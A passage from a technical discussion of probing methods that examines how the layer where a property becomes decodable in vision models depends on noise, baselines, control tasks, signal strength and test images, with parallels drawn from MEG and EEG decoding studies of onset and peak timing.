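$$\sigma^*_\ell = \min\{\sigma : \text{accuracy on } h_\ell + \varepsilon \text{ is below } 0.6\}, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I),$$

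where $\sigma$ can be 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 or 10. A layer whose probe survives all five gets a 10.

Fragility did reveal differences that accuracy missed. At step 4,000 every layer had a critical noise of 10. By step 36,000 the late layers were still at 10, while the early layers averaged 1.8. In another experiment, Reblitz-Richardson trained three copies of the model further on different texts. The copies' best probe accuracies were 74%, 75% and 75%, but their average critical noise was 7.4, 5.6 and 6.9.

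The measure has a serious flaw for comparing layers, though, because the noise is in raw activation units and activations differ in size between layers. If a later layer held the same pattern with every activation three times larger, its critical noise would be three times higher. Residual streams often grow with depth, so late layers may look robust for that reason alone. Reblitz-Richardson mentions the obvious control, scaling the noise to each layer's activations, but has not run it. The measure is also coarse, because the five noise levels are about a factor of three apart and the cap at 10 makes all very robust layers tie.

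The ceiling problem also affects comparisons between properties. Suppose every test image lies at the same distance $m$ from the probe's decision boundary. A probe that starts at 96% accuracy falls below 60% when the noise reaches about $3.6m$, while one that starts at 77% does so at about $2.1m$ because it starts closer to 60%. Reblitz-Richardson gives this as one possible reason why the critical noise for morality in context fell from 4.65 to 2.46 between steps 7,000 and 30,000. The other is that the representation became more brittle.

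### Rescaling by chance and ceiling

The most direct correction is to put both curves on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$s_\ell = \frac{M_\ell - c}{\max_k M_k - c},$$

where $c$ is the chance level. This removes differences in chance level, and it cancels random label errors exactly, since they shrink the numerator and the denominator alike. Accumulation depth uses nearly the same scale, with the first layer's score in place of chance.

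Some researchers correct for a property's baseline accuracy but not for the highest accuracy a probe could reach. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) dated when 35 categories of words became decodable from a language model's output weights. It required balanced accuracy to be at least 55%, and at least five points above the category's score before training, for three snapshots in a row. This handles different starting points, but five points is a larger share of the possible gain for a category with a low ceiling. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses one minus the ratio of the probe's error to its error on shuffled targets. The result is 0 for a probe that does no better than on shuffled data and 1 for a perfect one, so it works for quantities such as distance. It doesn't account for how close to 1 a probe could realistically get.

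Dividing by the maximum causes problems beyond the noise in the maximum itself. It gives a property that gains two points over chance the same range as one that gains forty, which magnifies the first property's noise twenty times as much as the second's. The maximum also reflects the limits of both the model and the labels, and only outside evidence, such as how often two people agree on the labels, can separate them.

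Even after a perfect rescaling, the order of two properties can depend on whether their gains are measured in accuracy or in bits. If the probe's errors fall equally on both answers, an accuracy $a$ corresponds to $1 - H(a)$ bits of information about a balanced yes-or-no label, where $H(a) = -a\log_2 a - (1-a)\log_2(1-a)$. Going from 50% to 73.5% is half of B's gain in accuracy but only about a fifth of its gain in bits. On the same curves, A reaches half of its accuracy gain first (layer 4, versus layer 5 for B), but B reaches half of its gain in bits first (layer 6, versus layer 7 for A).

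### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can also score well because it has learned the task from examples, with little help from the representation. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by giving the probe a control task with meaningless answers. For part-of-speech tagging, each distinct word gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it occurs, so the probe can do well only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They call the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task selectivity.

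Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo, an older language model with two layers above its word vectors. On the first of these layers, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The linear probe's accuracy was higher on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0), so the correction changed which layer looked best.

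The second layer's higher selectivity may not mean that it represents parts of speech better. Its real-task score is lower, and it is more selective only because its control score, about 65%, is lower by a larger margin. Deeper layers often retain less information about the exact input word or patch, so control scores tend to fall with depth, and subtracting them shifts the peak towards later layers. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a related objection. Control tasks assume that the representation can't help a probe predict random labels, but a representation that records word identity does help if the labels depend on word identity. The paper's probe scored 74.5% on random tags, which would make it the least selective of those tested, although the paper's other evidence pointed the opposite way.

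Image patches don't recur the way words do, so vision needs a different control. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapted the idea to states in a language model's written reasoning. One of its controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position in the chain, so that a control probe can use only position. The same method would suit Sanghavi's depth probes. Shuffling distances across photographs between patches at the same position would preserve the tendency of lower patches to be closer. The gap between the real and control scores would then measure the information about distance that the probe extracts beyond what the patch's position provides.

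Selectivity doesn't put two properties on a common scale. *Inside the Loop* requires a probe's accuracy to exceed its accuracy on shuffled labels by 0.5, which is demanding but possible for a task with many answers. On a balanced yes-or-no question, a probe on shuffled labels scores about 0.5, so the same margin would require perfect accuracy.

### Counting the bits

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replace accuracy with a measure of how hard the probe has to work. Suppose two people both have the activations, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other in as few bits as possible. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without any compression. Both then train the same probe on those labels, and the sender uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue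 until all the labels have gone across. With $K$ classes and $t_1$ labels in the first block, the total is

$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_i \log_2 p_{\theta_i}(\text{labels in block } i+1 \mid \text{activations}),$$

where $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on the first $i$ blocks. If a few examples are enough to learn the property, the later blocks are cheap almost from the start. A property that the probe can learn only by memorising costs many bits, however high its final accuracy.

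The method detects cases where accuracy is misleading. On ELMo's word vectors, a large probe scored higher on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the random tags took 302 kilobits to send, compared with 173 for the real ones. The method's results can also vary less between random seeds. Part-of-speech tagging accuracy was higher on ELMo's first layer with one seed (97.48% against 97.31%) and on its second with another (97.48% against 97.38%), while the code lengths were consistently shorter for the first.

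Voita and Titov also used a variational code, which directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights. They report that the two codes agree, but the codes sometimes differ on which layer is best. In their larger comparison, the variational code is shortest at the first layer for all seven tasks. The block-by-block code is shortest at the second layer for recognising types of names (26 kilobits, against 27 at the first layer) and for classifying relations between words (8.6 against 8.8). These gaps are small, but so are many gaps between neighbouring layers in a vision transformer.

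Comparing different properties is harder because the seven tasks have between 2 and 66 classes and between 6,851 and about 2.1 million training examples. Voita and Titov divide the length of an uncompressed code, $n\log_2 K$, by $L$. This compression ratio accounts for the number of classes but not for the amount of data. Suppose learning a yes-or-no property takes 2,000 bits once, and each label then takes 0.1 bits. For the same property in the same layer, the ratio is 10,000/3,000, or 3.3, with 10,000 examples and 9.8 with a million. The uncompressed code also ignores class frequencies, so a property with a rare positive class looks compressible even if the activations contain nothing about it.

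*Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (2020) finds that both accuracy and description length depend on the size of the data set. It proposes counting the examples a probe needs to reach a chosen error level, or adding up its loss above that level, in bits, as it learns. These measures stop changing with the amount of data once there is enough, and they show when there is too little. But researchers have to choose the error level, and a level that is easy to reach with clean labels may be impossible with noisy ones. The results still depend on the type of probe.

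Usable information, as Xu and colleagues defined it, makes that dependence explicit. Its first term is the error without the activations, so it corrects for the number of classes and their balance. Dividing by that term gives the share of uncertainty that the probe removes. The measure does not correct for label errors, small samples or the choice of probe family. The choice of family can affect one property more than another. Sanghavi got different results with linear and MLP probes on whether depth peaks after boundaries. Both results correctly measure usable information for their own probe family, and neither family is a more justified standard.

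### Testing a difference in onset

Researchers often conclude that a model represents property A before property B because the probe for A is significantly above chance at layer 3 and the probe for B is not. Suppose that, with 200 test images each, the probe for A gets 113 right and the probe for B gets 110. Significance at the 5% level requires 112, so only A's result is significant. But the accuracies are 56.5% and 55%, and the standard error of their difference is about 5 points if the probes' errors are independent. This is almost no evidence that A is more readable than B at layer 3, let alone that it became readable earlier. B's nonsignificant result also doesn't show that its probe is at chance.

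The claim is about a difference in onsets, so researchers should put the uncertainty on that difference:

$$D = \ell_{\text{onset}}(B) - \ell_{\text{onset}}(A).$$

Researchers can use a bootstrap to estimate how much $D$, the onset layer of property B minus that of property A, varies with the choice of test images. They fix the onset rule and its thresholds in advance, then draw as many images as the test set contains, with replacement, and use the same draw at every layer. They then recompute both accuracy curves, find both onsets and record $D$. After 2,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the $D$ values give an interval. If the whole interval is above zero, the data support A having the earlier onset under that rule.

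Rahimimovassagh and colleagues also compute contrasts within each resample instead of comparing separately resampled estimates, though they did this only for differences in score because their onsets tied. If both properties are labeled on the same photographs, each resample should use the same draw of photographs for both, since a draw with many blurry images will delay both onsets. If each onset has a standard deviation of one layer and their correlation is 0.8, their difference has a standard deviation of 0.63 layers. Treating them as independent would give 1.41. Properties from separate image collections, like Sanghavi's boundaries and depth, need separate draws, so the interval for their difference is wider.

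Some resamples may produce no onset. Dropping them would bias the result towards early onsets, so it is better to count the onset as later than the last layer and leave that end of the interval open. Resampling only the test images also leaves out the variation due to which training images were sampled. That variation can be large, as the range from step 4,000 to step 7,000 for morality in context suggests. Refitting the probes on resampled training images includes it, but takes much more computing. Eight properties make 28 pairs to compare, so a few intervals may exclude zero by chance. When Rahimimovassagh and colleagues corrected for 18 comparisons of scores, two whose intervals had excluded zero no longer counted as differences.

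A bootstrap won't reveal that a gap between two properties comes from signal strength. Suppose both properties make 10%, 30% and 60% of their total accuracy gain by layers 3, 4 and 5, but one gains 40 points and the other gains 10. With 200 test images, the threshold is 55.8%, which the stronger property crosses at layer 4 and the weaker one at layer 5. With 20,000 images, the threshold is lower and both cross it at layer 3.

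One easy check is to flip some of the test labels for the property with the higher ceiling until the two ceilings match. Flipping 24.5% of B's labels lowers its ceiling from 97% to 74%. With 200 test images, B's onset is still layer 5, three layers after A's, and B still reaches 70% at layer 6, two layers before A. The two rules give different orders for A and B because the curves have different shapes, and would do so even if the ceilings were equal.

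## What a probe can read without learned features

A probe can beat chance at a layer even if the model has learned nothing about the property. The property may already be readable from the pixels, a layer with random weights may make it easier to read, or the probe may rely on something correlated with it. A threshold calibrated on shuffled labels doesn't rule out any of these. For example, Sanghavi's depth probe had an average error of about 0.107 on an untrained transformer and 0.0875 on the trained one.

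Raw pixels can be enough for a high score. *Conditional Predictive Sufficient Statistics for Visual Representation Learning* (2026) reports that a linear classifier on pixels alone gets 91.6% right on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 32.1% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Chance is about 10% for both. The paper also probes a trained vision model at its last token. On MNIST, accuracy rises to 87.3% at an intermediate block and then falls. That looks like a normal accuracy curve, yet no layer does as well as the pixels. (The comparison favours the pixels, since that classifier gets the whole image and the probe gets one token.)

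A linear probe can be more accurate on the output of random layers than on the pixels. Alain and Bengio probed a small convolutional network for MNIST before training it, and the probe's error fell from 8% to 2% across the random layers. The biggest improvement came where the network first sets negative sums to zero. A layer with many random weighted sums, each cut off at zero, often contains, by chance, a unit that lets a linear probe tell when exactly one of two other units is on.

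### Colour, shape and texture before training

Hermann and Lampinen studied untrained networks with synthetic images whose features they controlled. In their Navon images, a format borrowed from psychology, many small copies of one letter form a large version of another. The large letter counts as the shape and the small one as the texture. The 26 letters make 650 pairs of different letters, and each pair appears in five positions, which gives 3,250 images. The Trifeature set has 100 versions of each combination of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours, or 100,000 images. The features were uncorrelated in the images used for the probes, so a probe could not predict an object's shape from its colour.

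Linear probes were fitted to AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and to ResNet-50, both with random weights. In the Trifeature images, colour was the most decodable feature in both architectures, followed by shape and then texture. Probes decoded colour perfectly from ResNet-50 and from AlexNet's last convolutional layer. In the Navon images, probes on that AlexNet layer identified both shape and texture with more than 60% accuracy, against a chance level of 4.3%. Probes on ResNet-50 reached only about 25%, so the choice of architecture changed accuracy by more than a factor of two without any training.

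Accuracy dropped in the two layers that follow AlexNet's convolutional layers, possibly because Hermann and Lampinen had narrowed them to 29 units each for Trifeature and 95 for Navon, while the last convolutional layer has 9,216. They describe the effect of width as an open question. They also probed only the upper layers of both networks, so the study doesn't show where each property first becomes decodable. It does show that properties can remain decodable through most of an untrained network, and that some remain more decodable than others.

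Agreement between models is weak evidence of learning, because untrained networks also agree with one another. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) compared 79 architectures with random weights, using a score for how well the dimensions of one network's representation recur in others. Untrained networks scored 0.223 among themselves, far above the noise level of 0.030, but only 0.047 against trained networks. Little of what untrained networks share therefore matches what trained networks share, at least in the next-to-last layer, so an order found in untrained networks may not hold after training.

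### What training adds and removes

Hermann and Lampinen next trained networks to classify one feature while the others were irrelevant. Probe accuracy for the trained feature rose above its untrained level wherever there was room. Accuracy for the other features fell below the untrained level but stayed above chance. A shape probe on a network trained to name colours therefore beats chance, although training made shape harder to read. (The comparison isn't quite like for like, since they normalised the images for the trained networks and not for the untrained ones.)

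They also trained networks on images where two features each predicted the label every time. With colour and shape, colour became almost perfectly decodable from AlexNet, while shape became less decodable than before training in two of the three layers they probed. With shape and texture, shape was more decodable after training. In both cases, the more decodable feature had also been easier to decode from the untrained network.

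This head start sometimes outweighed reliability. In a separate experiment without images, a small network could use an easy feature, readable from a weighted sum of its inputs, or a hard one, which depended on whether exactly one of two conditions held. The network preferred the easy feature even when the easy feature matched the label only 80% of the time and the hard one matched it 90% of the time.

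*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separated a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it). Each image contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each partly predicted the label. When the circle was larger, ResNet-18 relied on it too much, even when its colour was the less reliable predictor. Among simpler models, linear ones showed little of this bias, but one hidden layer was enough to produce it and more layers increased it. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that the measured availability of a misleading feature rises with its correlation with the correct label, so the two factors are hard to separate in practice.

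Probes may therefore read colour at an earlier layer than shape in a trained model partly because the architecture and the images made colour easier to read before training. Training can then widen the gap, because the network builds on the feature that was already easy to read.

### An onset that moves with the test images

Features in photographs are correlated, unlike those in Trifeature. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* measured how much this matters for telling the foreground object (the figure) from the background (the ground). The researchers trained a linear probe at each layer of 25 Base and Large vision transformers to classify single patches as figure or ground in photographs with one dominant object. The models included some trained to recognise objects, some to match images with text and some to fill in missing patches. The researchers then tested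 the probes, without retraining, on artificial images.

In the texture-swapped images, random textures or colours replace the originals but the outlines stay. The other images contain abstract regions that differ in one respect, such as which side of a curved border is convex. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy among the 25 models, with each model tested at the layer that did best on validation photographs. The position baseline uses only how often each location belonged to the figure in the training photographs.

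| Test images | Probes trained on photographs | Position baseline | Probes trained on the same kind of image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 95.8–98.2% | 79.8% | – |
| Textures swapped | 85.8–98.6% | 79.8% | 96.4–99.7% |
| Surrounded shape | 78.7–98.6% | 72.1% | 96.7–99.9% |
| Convex region | 55.5–73.0% | 53.1% | 87.9–97.7% |
| Parallel outlines | 49.8–65.2% | 49.6% | 78.4–91.8% |
| Symmetric region | 50.1–56.7% | 50.1% | 60.7–81.8% |

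The position baseline classifies almost 80% of the patches in photographs correctly without using the image, because photographers tend to put the object near the centre. Probes on transformers with random weights did much worse than those on trained ones, so the high scores require learning. The texture-swapped images are a weaker test than they seem, because a rule that is given the exact outlines and chooses the figure by area gets 94.4% on them, a higher score than nine of the 25 models. Area can't explain high scores on the surrounded shapes, where the same rule gets only 66.0%.

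These scores are from the best layers. Early-layer probes beat chance only on the photographs, so with the same model, probes and threshold, an onset rule would place figure-ground information near the start of the model for photographs and several layers later for the artificial images. The peak can also move, since in some models, layers after the one chosen on photographs responded more strongly to convexity and parallel outlines.

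A small share of ordinary photographs in the test set is enough to bring the early onset back. Suppose that early layers contain only an accompanying cue that identifies the figure 80% of the time in photographs and is useless in controlled images. If a share $m$ of a balanced test set consists of photographs, an early probe scores

$$0.8m + 0.5(1-m) = 0.5 + 0.3m.$$

With 200 independent test cases and a threshold of 55.8%, the onset moves to the early layers once photographs make up about a fifth of the test set. With 20,000 cases, the threshold falls to 50.6%, and a 2% share of photographs is enough to move the onset. A larger test set makes the problem worse because the rule can then detect a weaker cue.

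However, a probe can fail on controlled images even when the early layers represent the property, because it learned its weights on photographs and those weights may not suit how the property is represented in unfamiliar images. A controlled test can therefore put the property's onset too late, just as a test on photographs can put it too early. The last column of the table shows how large the effect of the training images can be. For the convex regions, no probe trained on photographs scored above 73.0%, but probes trained on controlled images scored at least 87.9% in every model. The paper takes this to mean that convexity is readable but only weakly linked to what the model treats as figure.

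A controlled test can also show no onset at any layer tested. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (2026) trained probes on an early, a middle and a deep layer to sort photographs of textures, then tested them on artificial textures generated from the same collection. The probes did not generalise at any of the three depths.

### Reading a colour that isn't there

A probe can also predict one property from another that the model does represent. Chen, Frank and Kementchedjhieva (2026), in *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders*, probed for the usual colour of an object, such as yellow for a banana, using images converted to greyscale. They collected up to five images for each of 708 kinds of object, each kind having one of ten usual colours. They also evened out the brightness so that a probe could not tell white objects from black ones just by how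 light they were.

The probes' training data excluded the kinds of objects used to test them. A probe trained on bananas could learn to match their shape with the label "yellow", but when bananas are held out, it has to rely on whatever a black-and-white banana has in common with other yellow things. Even so, the best layer of each of five trained models scored between 40.2% and 43.8%, compared with 13.98% for always guessing white, the most common colour.

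The scores for DINOv2 in its Base size show how many sources a single "colour" probe can draw on:

| Input image | Best-layer accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full colour | 77.0% |
| Greyscale | 48.6% |
| Greyscale with brightness evened out | 43.8% |
| Always guessing white | 14.0% |

Removing colour lowers probe accuracy by 28 points and removing simple brightness cues lowers it by another 5, but accuracy stays about 30 points above the baseline. To check that no information about the visible colour remained, Chen and colleagues used pairs of images in which the second copy showed the object in an unusual colour, such as a blue strawberry. Probes could not recover the unusual colour from the greyscale versions, but they still predicted the object's usual colour better than the baseline.

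Chen and colleagues then trained a second set of probes to predict the object. In the later layers of four of the five models, the colour probe's prediction matched the usual colour of the predicted object about 55–65% of the time, even when the object prediction was wrong. The colour probe predicted the real object's colour less often than this, so many of its errors were apparently the right colour for a different object.

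The agreement is good evidence that the two predictions use the same information, but it doesn't show that the model retrieves a colour for each object. Two linear probes on the same activations will tend to make related errors, because activations that resemble those for a lemon will often push both probes towards the answer for a lemon. Accuracy for colour and for object identity also rose in similar layers, with strong rank correlations, but any two curves that mostly rise with depth will correlate. In some models colour accuracy was high before object recognition peaked, and in others it fell in late layers while object recognition kept improving. Chen and colleagues say that a colour signal in layers where recognition is still weak may come from lower-level regularities, such as texture, or from a rough representation of the object.

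The meaning of a colour onset therefore depends on the input. With full-colour images, it mostly reflects the visible colour, which a probe can read from the start. With greyscale images, it marks the first layer with a cue that lets the probe guess the colour. That cue could be leafy texture in an early layer or a recognised plant in a later one.

### What an onset means after each correction

Researchers can subtract a pixel probe's score from every layer's score. The onset is then the first layer where the property is easier to read than in the image. By that layer the network has made the property more explicit, though random weights could have done that too. A property that is perfectly readable from the pixels, such as average redness, can never have such an onset, so the correction removes it from the order even though it was available first. The pixel probe also needs enough training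 images. A 224 by 224 color image has 150,528 values, so with few images the probe overfits and its score comes out too low.

Subtracting an untrained copy's probe accuracy from the trained model's at each layer gives the property's onset, the first layer where training has made it easier to read. Training may not have created a new representation at that layer. Suppose probe accuracy is 80% at every layer of the trained model, while in the untrained copy it starts at 80% and drops by two points per layer. Under a rule that requires a lead of five points, the onset is layer 4, where the untrained copy has fallen to 74%. Training has only preserved the property there. Conversely, shape would have no onset in the upper layers of Hermann and Lampinen's colour-trained networks, because it scores lower there than in the untrained networks.

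Held-out cue combinations change the test images instead of subtracting a score. The onset becomes the first layer where the probe still works without the cues that the researcher has broken. This does not control for cues that nobody thought of. It is safer to break the correlations in the training images as well, as Hermann and Lampinen did, because otherwise nothing in training discourages the probe from using a cue that always predicts the label. The choice of probe may matter too. If probes behave like the networks in the 2023 shortcut study, an MLP probe will rely more on an easy cue than a linear probe will.

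Subtraction has a general flaw, which Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, pointed out for language models. Suppose the pixels settle whether a patch contains a boundary for the 40% of patches with strong contrast, and a layer settles it for a different 40%. Each probe guesses on the rest, so both score 70% and the difference is zero. But a probe that can use both sources scores 90%. Hewitt and colleagues therefore give the probe the baseline $B$ and the layer's activations $H$ together, and measure

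$$\mathrm{Score}([B;H]) - \mathrm{Score}([B;0]),$$

where the zeros stand in for the missing activations. In the example, the layer gets credit for 20 points.

Conditioning on the input word vectors changed the results for parts of speech in RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. With simple subtraction, the information seemed to decay in later layers. After conditioning, the information that the word vectors did not already supply persisted much deeper into the network. Conditioning did not change the pattern for names or sentiment. A vision researcher could use raw pixels or the tokens at layer 0 as the baseline, and test at which layer a property becomes readable beyond what the baseline provides.

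### Information that nobody had to learn is still available

Defenders of the plain onset can reply that a later layer can use information regardless of its source. Even if colour passes through the early layers only because random filters would preserve it too, layer 5 can still use it. The figure-ground paper makes the related point that attention applies weighted sums to the tokens, so the next block can in principle access whatever a linear probe can read. On this view, subtracting a baseline measures what training contributed rather than when information becomes available, which is what the onset was meant to measure.

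Hermann and Lampinen's results support the reply, because the features preserved in the untrained layers predicted well which features the trained network would use. A correction that discards those preserved features would discard the ones the network is most likely to use.

A probe can also miss information that later layers recover. Chen and colleagues probed the vision part of mPLUG-Owl, a model that answers questions about images, on greyscale pictures. Before the developers trained the vision part together with a language model, a probe on its best layer identified 64.4% of objects. Afterwards, the best layer's probe identified only 7.0%, yet probes inside the language model reached 57.5% on the same images. Most of the recovery happened in the small module that connects the two parts. The probes on the vision part read an average over all patches, so the information may have remained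 in individual patches.

When a probe relies on a correlated cue, the onset layer it finds belongs to the cue rather than the property being tested. If an early probe identifies the foreground by its central position, later layers have access to that position, but they still have to work out which region is the figure. Similarly, a colour probe may label a greyscale banana yellow because of its texture. Pixel and random-weight baselines address a different question. They help show whether a property is readable because of the image, the architecture or training, but they don't change the layer at which it becomes readable.

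## What brain recordings show about onsets and peaks

Neuroscientists have faced the same problem with time instead of layers. They show people pictures, record the brain's response and train a classifier on the recordings from each moment to predict a property of the picture. This gives a curve of accuracy over time, and researchers have used both its onset and its peak to argue about what the brain works out first. Their work shows that a weaker signal has a later measured onset even if it starts at the same moment as a stronger one, which also matters for vision models. The work doesn't establish whether the onset or the peak marks the moment when the brain represents a property.

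### Decoding a picture over time

Grootswagers, Wardle and Carlson (2017), in *Decoding Dynamic Brain Patterns from Evoked Responses*, explained the method with a worked example. Twenty people looked at pictures of 24 animate things, such as a dog, and 24 inanimate ones, such as a chair. Each picture appeared 32 times, for 66 milliseconds (ms) each time, while 160 sensors around the head recorded the brain's magnetic field (magnetoencephalography, or MEG). For every 5 ms of the recordings, the researchers trained a classifier to tell animate from inanimate and tested it on pictures it had not trained on. Accuracy stayed at chance until about 80 ms after a picture appeared, then remained above chance for almost all of the next half second.

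The recordings include the 100 ms before each picture appears, when there is nothing to decode, so a score above chance in that period means the analysis has a mistake. When Grootswagers and colleagues deliberately tested a classifier on its own training data, it scored above chance before the picture appeared. Layer-wise probing has no such period because the image is already in the model at layer 0, so researchers have to create a case with no signal by shuffling the labels.

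When repeats of the same picture were in both the training and the test data, the classifier could learn what individual pictures looked like, and accuracy was higher near the start of the curve. The difference shrank later in the curve, so this overlap is more likely to distort an onset than a late peak.

### When signal strength looks like timing

Grootswagers and colleagues warn that accuracies can be compared only if the noise level is the same. They showed the effect of noise by averaging recordings from repeats of the same picture before training the classifier. For the same brain activity, averaging four repeats raised accuracy considerably but hardly moved the onset.

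Signal strength can change the measured onset, as a simulation in the same paper shows. The researchers created three signals that all began at 50 ms and peaked at 100 ms, and differed only in strength. They added the same amount of noise to each and took the first significant time point as the onset. The strong signal had the earliest measured onset, and the weak signal had a much later one.

The two results are compatible. Averaging turns 32 noisy recordings of a picture into 8 cleaner ones but adds no data, so the total evidence for a faint early signal stays roughly the same. A weaker brain signal, however, provides less evidence from the same number of recordings. Because edge and depth signals are rarely equally strong, the simulation is the better guide to comparing them.

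Peak times depend less on signal strength than onset times do. Halving a signal's strength at every moment delays the point where it crosses a threshold, but doesn't change when it peaks. Noise can still move the measured peak if the top of the curve is flat. To correct for the delay in onsets, Grootswagers and colleagues describe a method from Isik and colleagues (2014), who matched the peaks by using less data for the condition with the higher peak, then measured the onsets. For probes, flipping some of the test labels for the more readable property, as in the example with A and B, also matches the peaks.

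*Beyond core object recognition* shows why it helps to report both onset and peak. With fully visible objects, decoding began at 79 ms and peaked at 139 ms. With 60% of each object covered, it began at 123 ms and peaked at 199 ms. Covering an object removes information about it, and the weaker signal could by itself explain the later onset. It wouldn't explain the 60 ms delay in the peak, so the peak is better evidence that the brain needed more time. The onset also became less certain, with its standard deviation rising from 3 to 15 ms, while the peak's rose only from 1 to 3 ms.

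Smoothing can also move an onset, but in the other direction, making it too early. Grootswagers and colleagues simulated a signal that switched on at 50 ms and applied a filter that removes changes faster than 30 Hz. The filtered signal became significant 40 ms too early because the filter had spread it backwards in time. Smoothing an accuracy curve across layers creates the same error, even though a frozen model can't send information back to an earlier layer. Averaging each score for property B with its two neighbours gives 60% at layer 4, so B's onset moves from layer 5 to layer 4.

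### Categories with early onsets and late peaks

In *Resolving human object recognition in space and time*, Cichy, Pantazis and Oliva (2014) compared broad categories with narrow ones. They recorded MEG while sixteen people viewed 92 pictures of faces, bodies and objects. For every pair of pictures, they trained a classifier to distinguish the two at each millisecond. They measured category information by how much more accurately the classifiers distinguished pictures from different categories than pictures from the same category. The table gives 95% intervals in brackets where the paper's text reports them.

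| Distinction | Onset (ms) | Peak (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| One picture from another | 48 (45–51) | 102 (98–107) |
| Faces from bodies | 56 (46–74) | 136 (131–140) |
| Human from animal faces | 70 (54–74) | 127 (122–133) |
| Human from animal bodies | 75 (64–113) | 170 (104–252) |
| Natural from artificial | 93 | 122 (107–254) |
| Animate from inanimate | by 70 | 157 (152–302) |

(Human and animal faces also had a second peak at 190 ms. The paper's discussion puts every onset except the one for naturalness between 48 and 70 ms, although its results give 75 ms for bodies.)

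The order of onsets and the order of peaks differ most for the distinction between natural and artificial objects, which has the latest onset of the six but the second-earliest peak. The time of that peak is uncertain. Its interval covers almost 150 ms, so its place in the order of peaks could easily change.

Cichy, Pantazis and Oliva conclude that the brain starts processing objects at all levels of category at once, and that the evidence then builds up at different speeds. The onsets are compatible with a simultaneous start but don't establish it. For four of the five category distinctions, the measured difference never rose above about 5 percentage points. A signal this weak would cross the threshold late even if it started together with the signal for single pictures, and its weakness could also hide a real delay of 10 or 20 ms. There is stronger evidence for the later peaks, because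 the researchers compared the delays between peaks directly, by resampling the participants. Single pictures peaked earlier than every category distinction except the one between human and animal bodies.

Other laboratories have found a similar contrast. According to Moerel (2025), several studies, including *Representational dynamics of object vision* (Carlson, Tovar and colleagues, 2013), found that category information follows a different time course from information about single objects, for which accuracy first peaks at around 120 ms. Moerel adds that a classifier uses any difference between two objects, including simple visual ones, so an early decoding time may not show when the brain can recognise an object regardless of how it is turned.

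Researchers can deal with that problem by changing the simple features between training and testing. Cichy, Khosla and colleagues (2016) did this for room size in *Dynamics of scene representations in the human brain*. They trained a classifier to tell small rooms from large ones using cluttered rooms and tested it on nearly empty ones, and vice versa. Signals for single scenes appeared at about 100 ms, while a signal for size that survived such changes appeared at about 250 ms. They also recalculated the delay between the two peaks in every resample of the participants, and researchers should do the same for the gap between two properties' layers.

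Brain researchers can also check whether the order in time matches the order of regions along the visual pathway. Cichy, Pantazis and Oliva scanned the same people with functional MRI, which is slow but shows where activity occurs. For each region and each moment, they measured how closely the similarities between pictures in the MRI responses matched those in the MEG signals. The match peaked at 101 ms for the primary visual cortex, the first cortical stage of vision, and at 132 ms for the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage. This supports a broad order from early to late regions, and the method doesn't require researchers to choose a property to test.

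They also tested whether early and later signals were the same. A classifier trained at around 100 ms still worked at times between 200 and 1,000 ms, even though the picture disappeared at 500 ms. Early information therefore stayed available in its original form while later processing went on. A similar test would be easy in a vision transformer, where every layer has the same width. If a depth probe trained at the onset layer also works at the peak layer, the model has probably strengthened a signal it already had. If the probe fails, the two layers encode depth differently, and the onset and the peak may belong to different representations.

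### What a significant cluster says about its edges

A half-second recording can contain hundreds of time points, and testing each one separately produces many false alarms. Researchers usually use a cluster-based test to avoid this. They compare two conditions at each time point, group neighbouring points that pass a lenient threshold, and add up the test statistics in each group. They then shuffle the condition labels many times, record the largest group total from each shuffle, and compare the original totals with those.

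The test gives one p-value for the whole cluster, so it can show that the conditions differ, but it doesn't control errors at the cluster's edges. *Enhancing reproducibility in developmental EEG research* therefore warns against using a cluster's start and end to claim that an effect occurred between two particular time points, as many researchers had done to find onsets.

Sassenhagen and Draschkow (2019) measured how inaccurate such onsets are. As Rousselet reports, they took real noise from one person's electroencephalography (EEG) recording, added an artificial signal to 50 trials, and compared these with 50 trials of noise alone. Over 10,000 repetitions, the most common estimated onset was later than the true one, but more than 20% of the estimates were too early, and more than 10% were wrong by at least 40 ms.

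Rousselet repeated the test with six methods to see whether the alternatives did better. The signal was a smooth bump that began at 160 ms and peaked at 250 ms, in artificial noise with the same frequencies as real EEG. The standard deviations in the table are calculated from the published variances.

| Method | Typical delay (ms) | Standard deviation (ms) | Too early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change-point detection | 24 | 16 | 5.6% |
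| Cluster sum | 34 | 13 | 0.3% |
| Cluster depth | 40 | 24 | 3.0% |
| Maximum statistic | 44 | 21 | 1.5% |
| False discovery rate (1995) | 22 | 61 | 32.3% |
| False discovery rate (2001) | 40 | 31 | 5.4% |

The cluster sum is the test described above. Cluster depth gives each point in a cluster its own p-value, based on how far the point is from the cluster's start. The maximum-statistic method sets one threshold for all time points, so that the largest value exceeds it in only 5% of the shuffled datasets.

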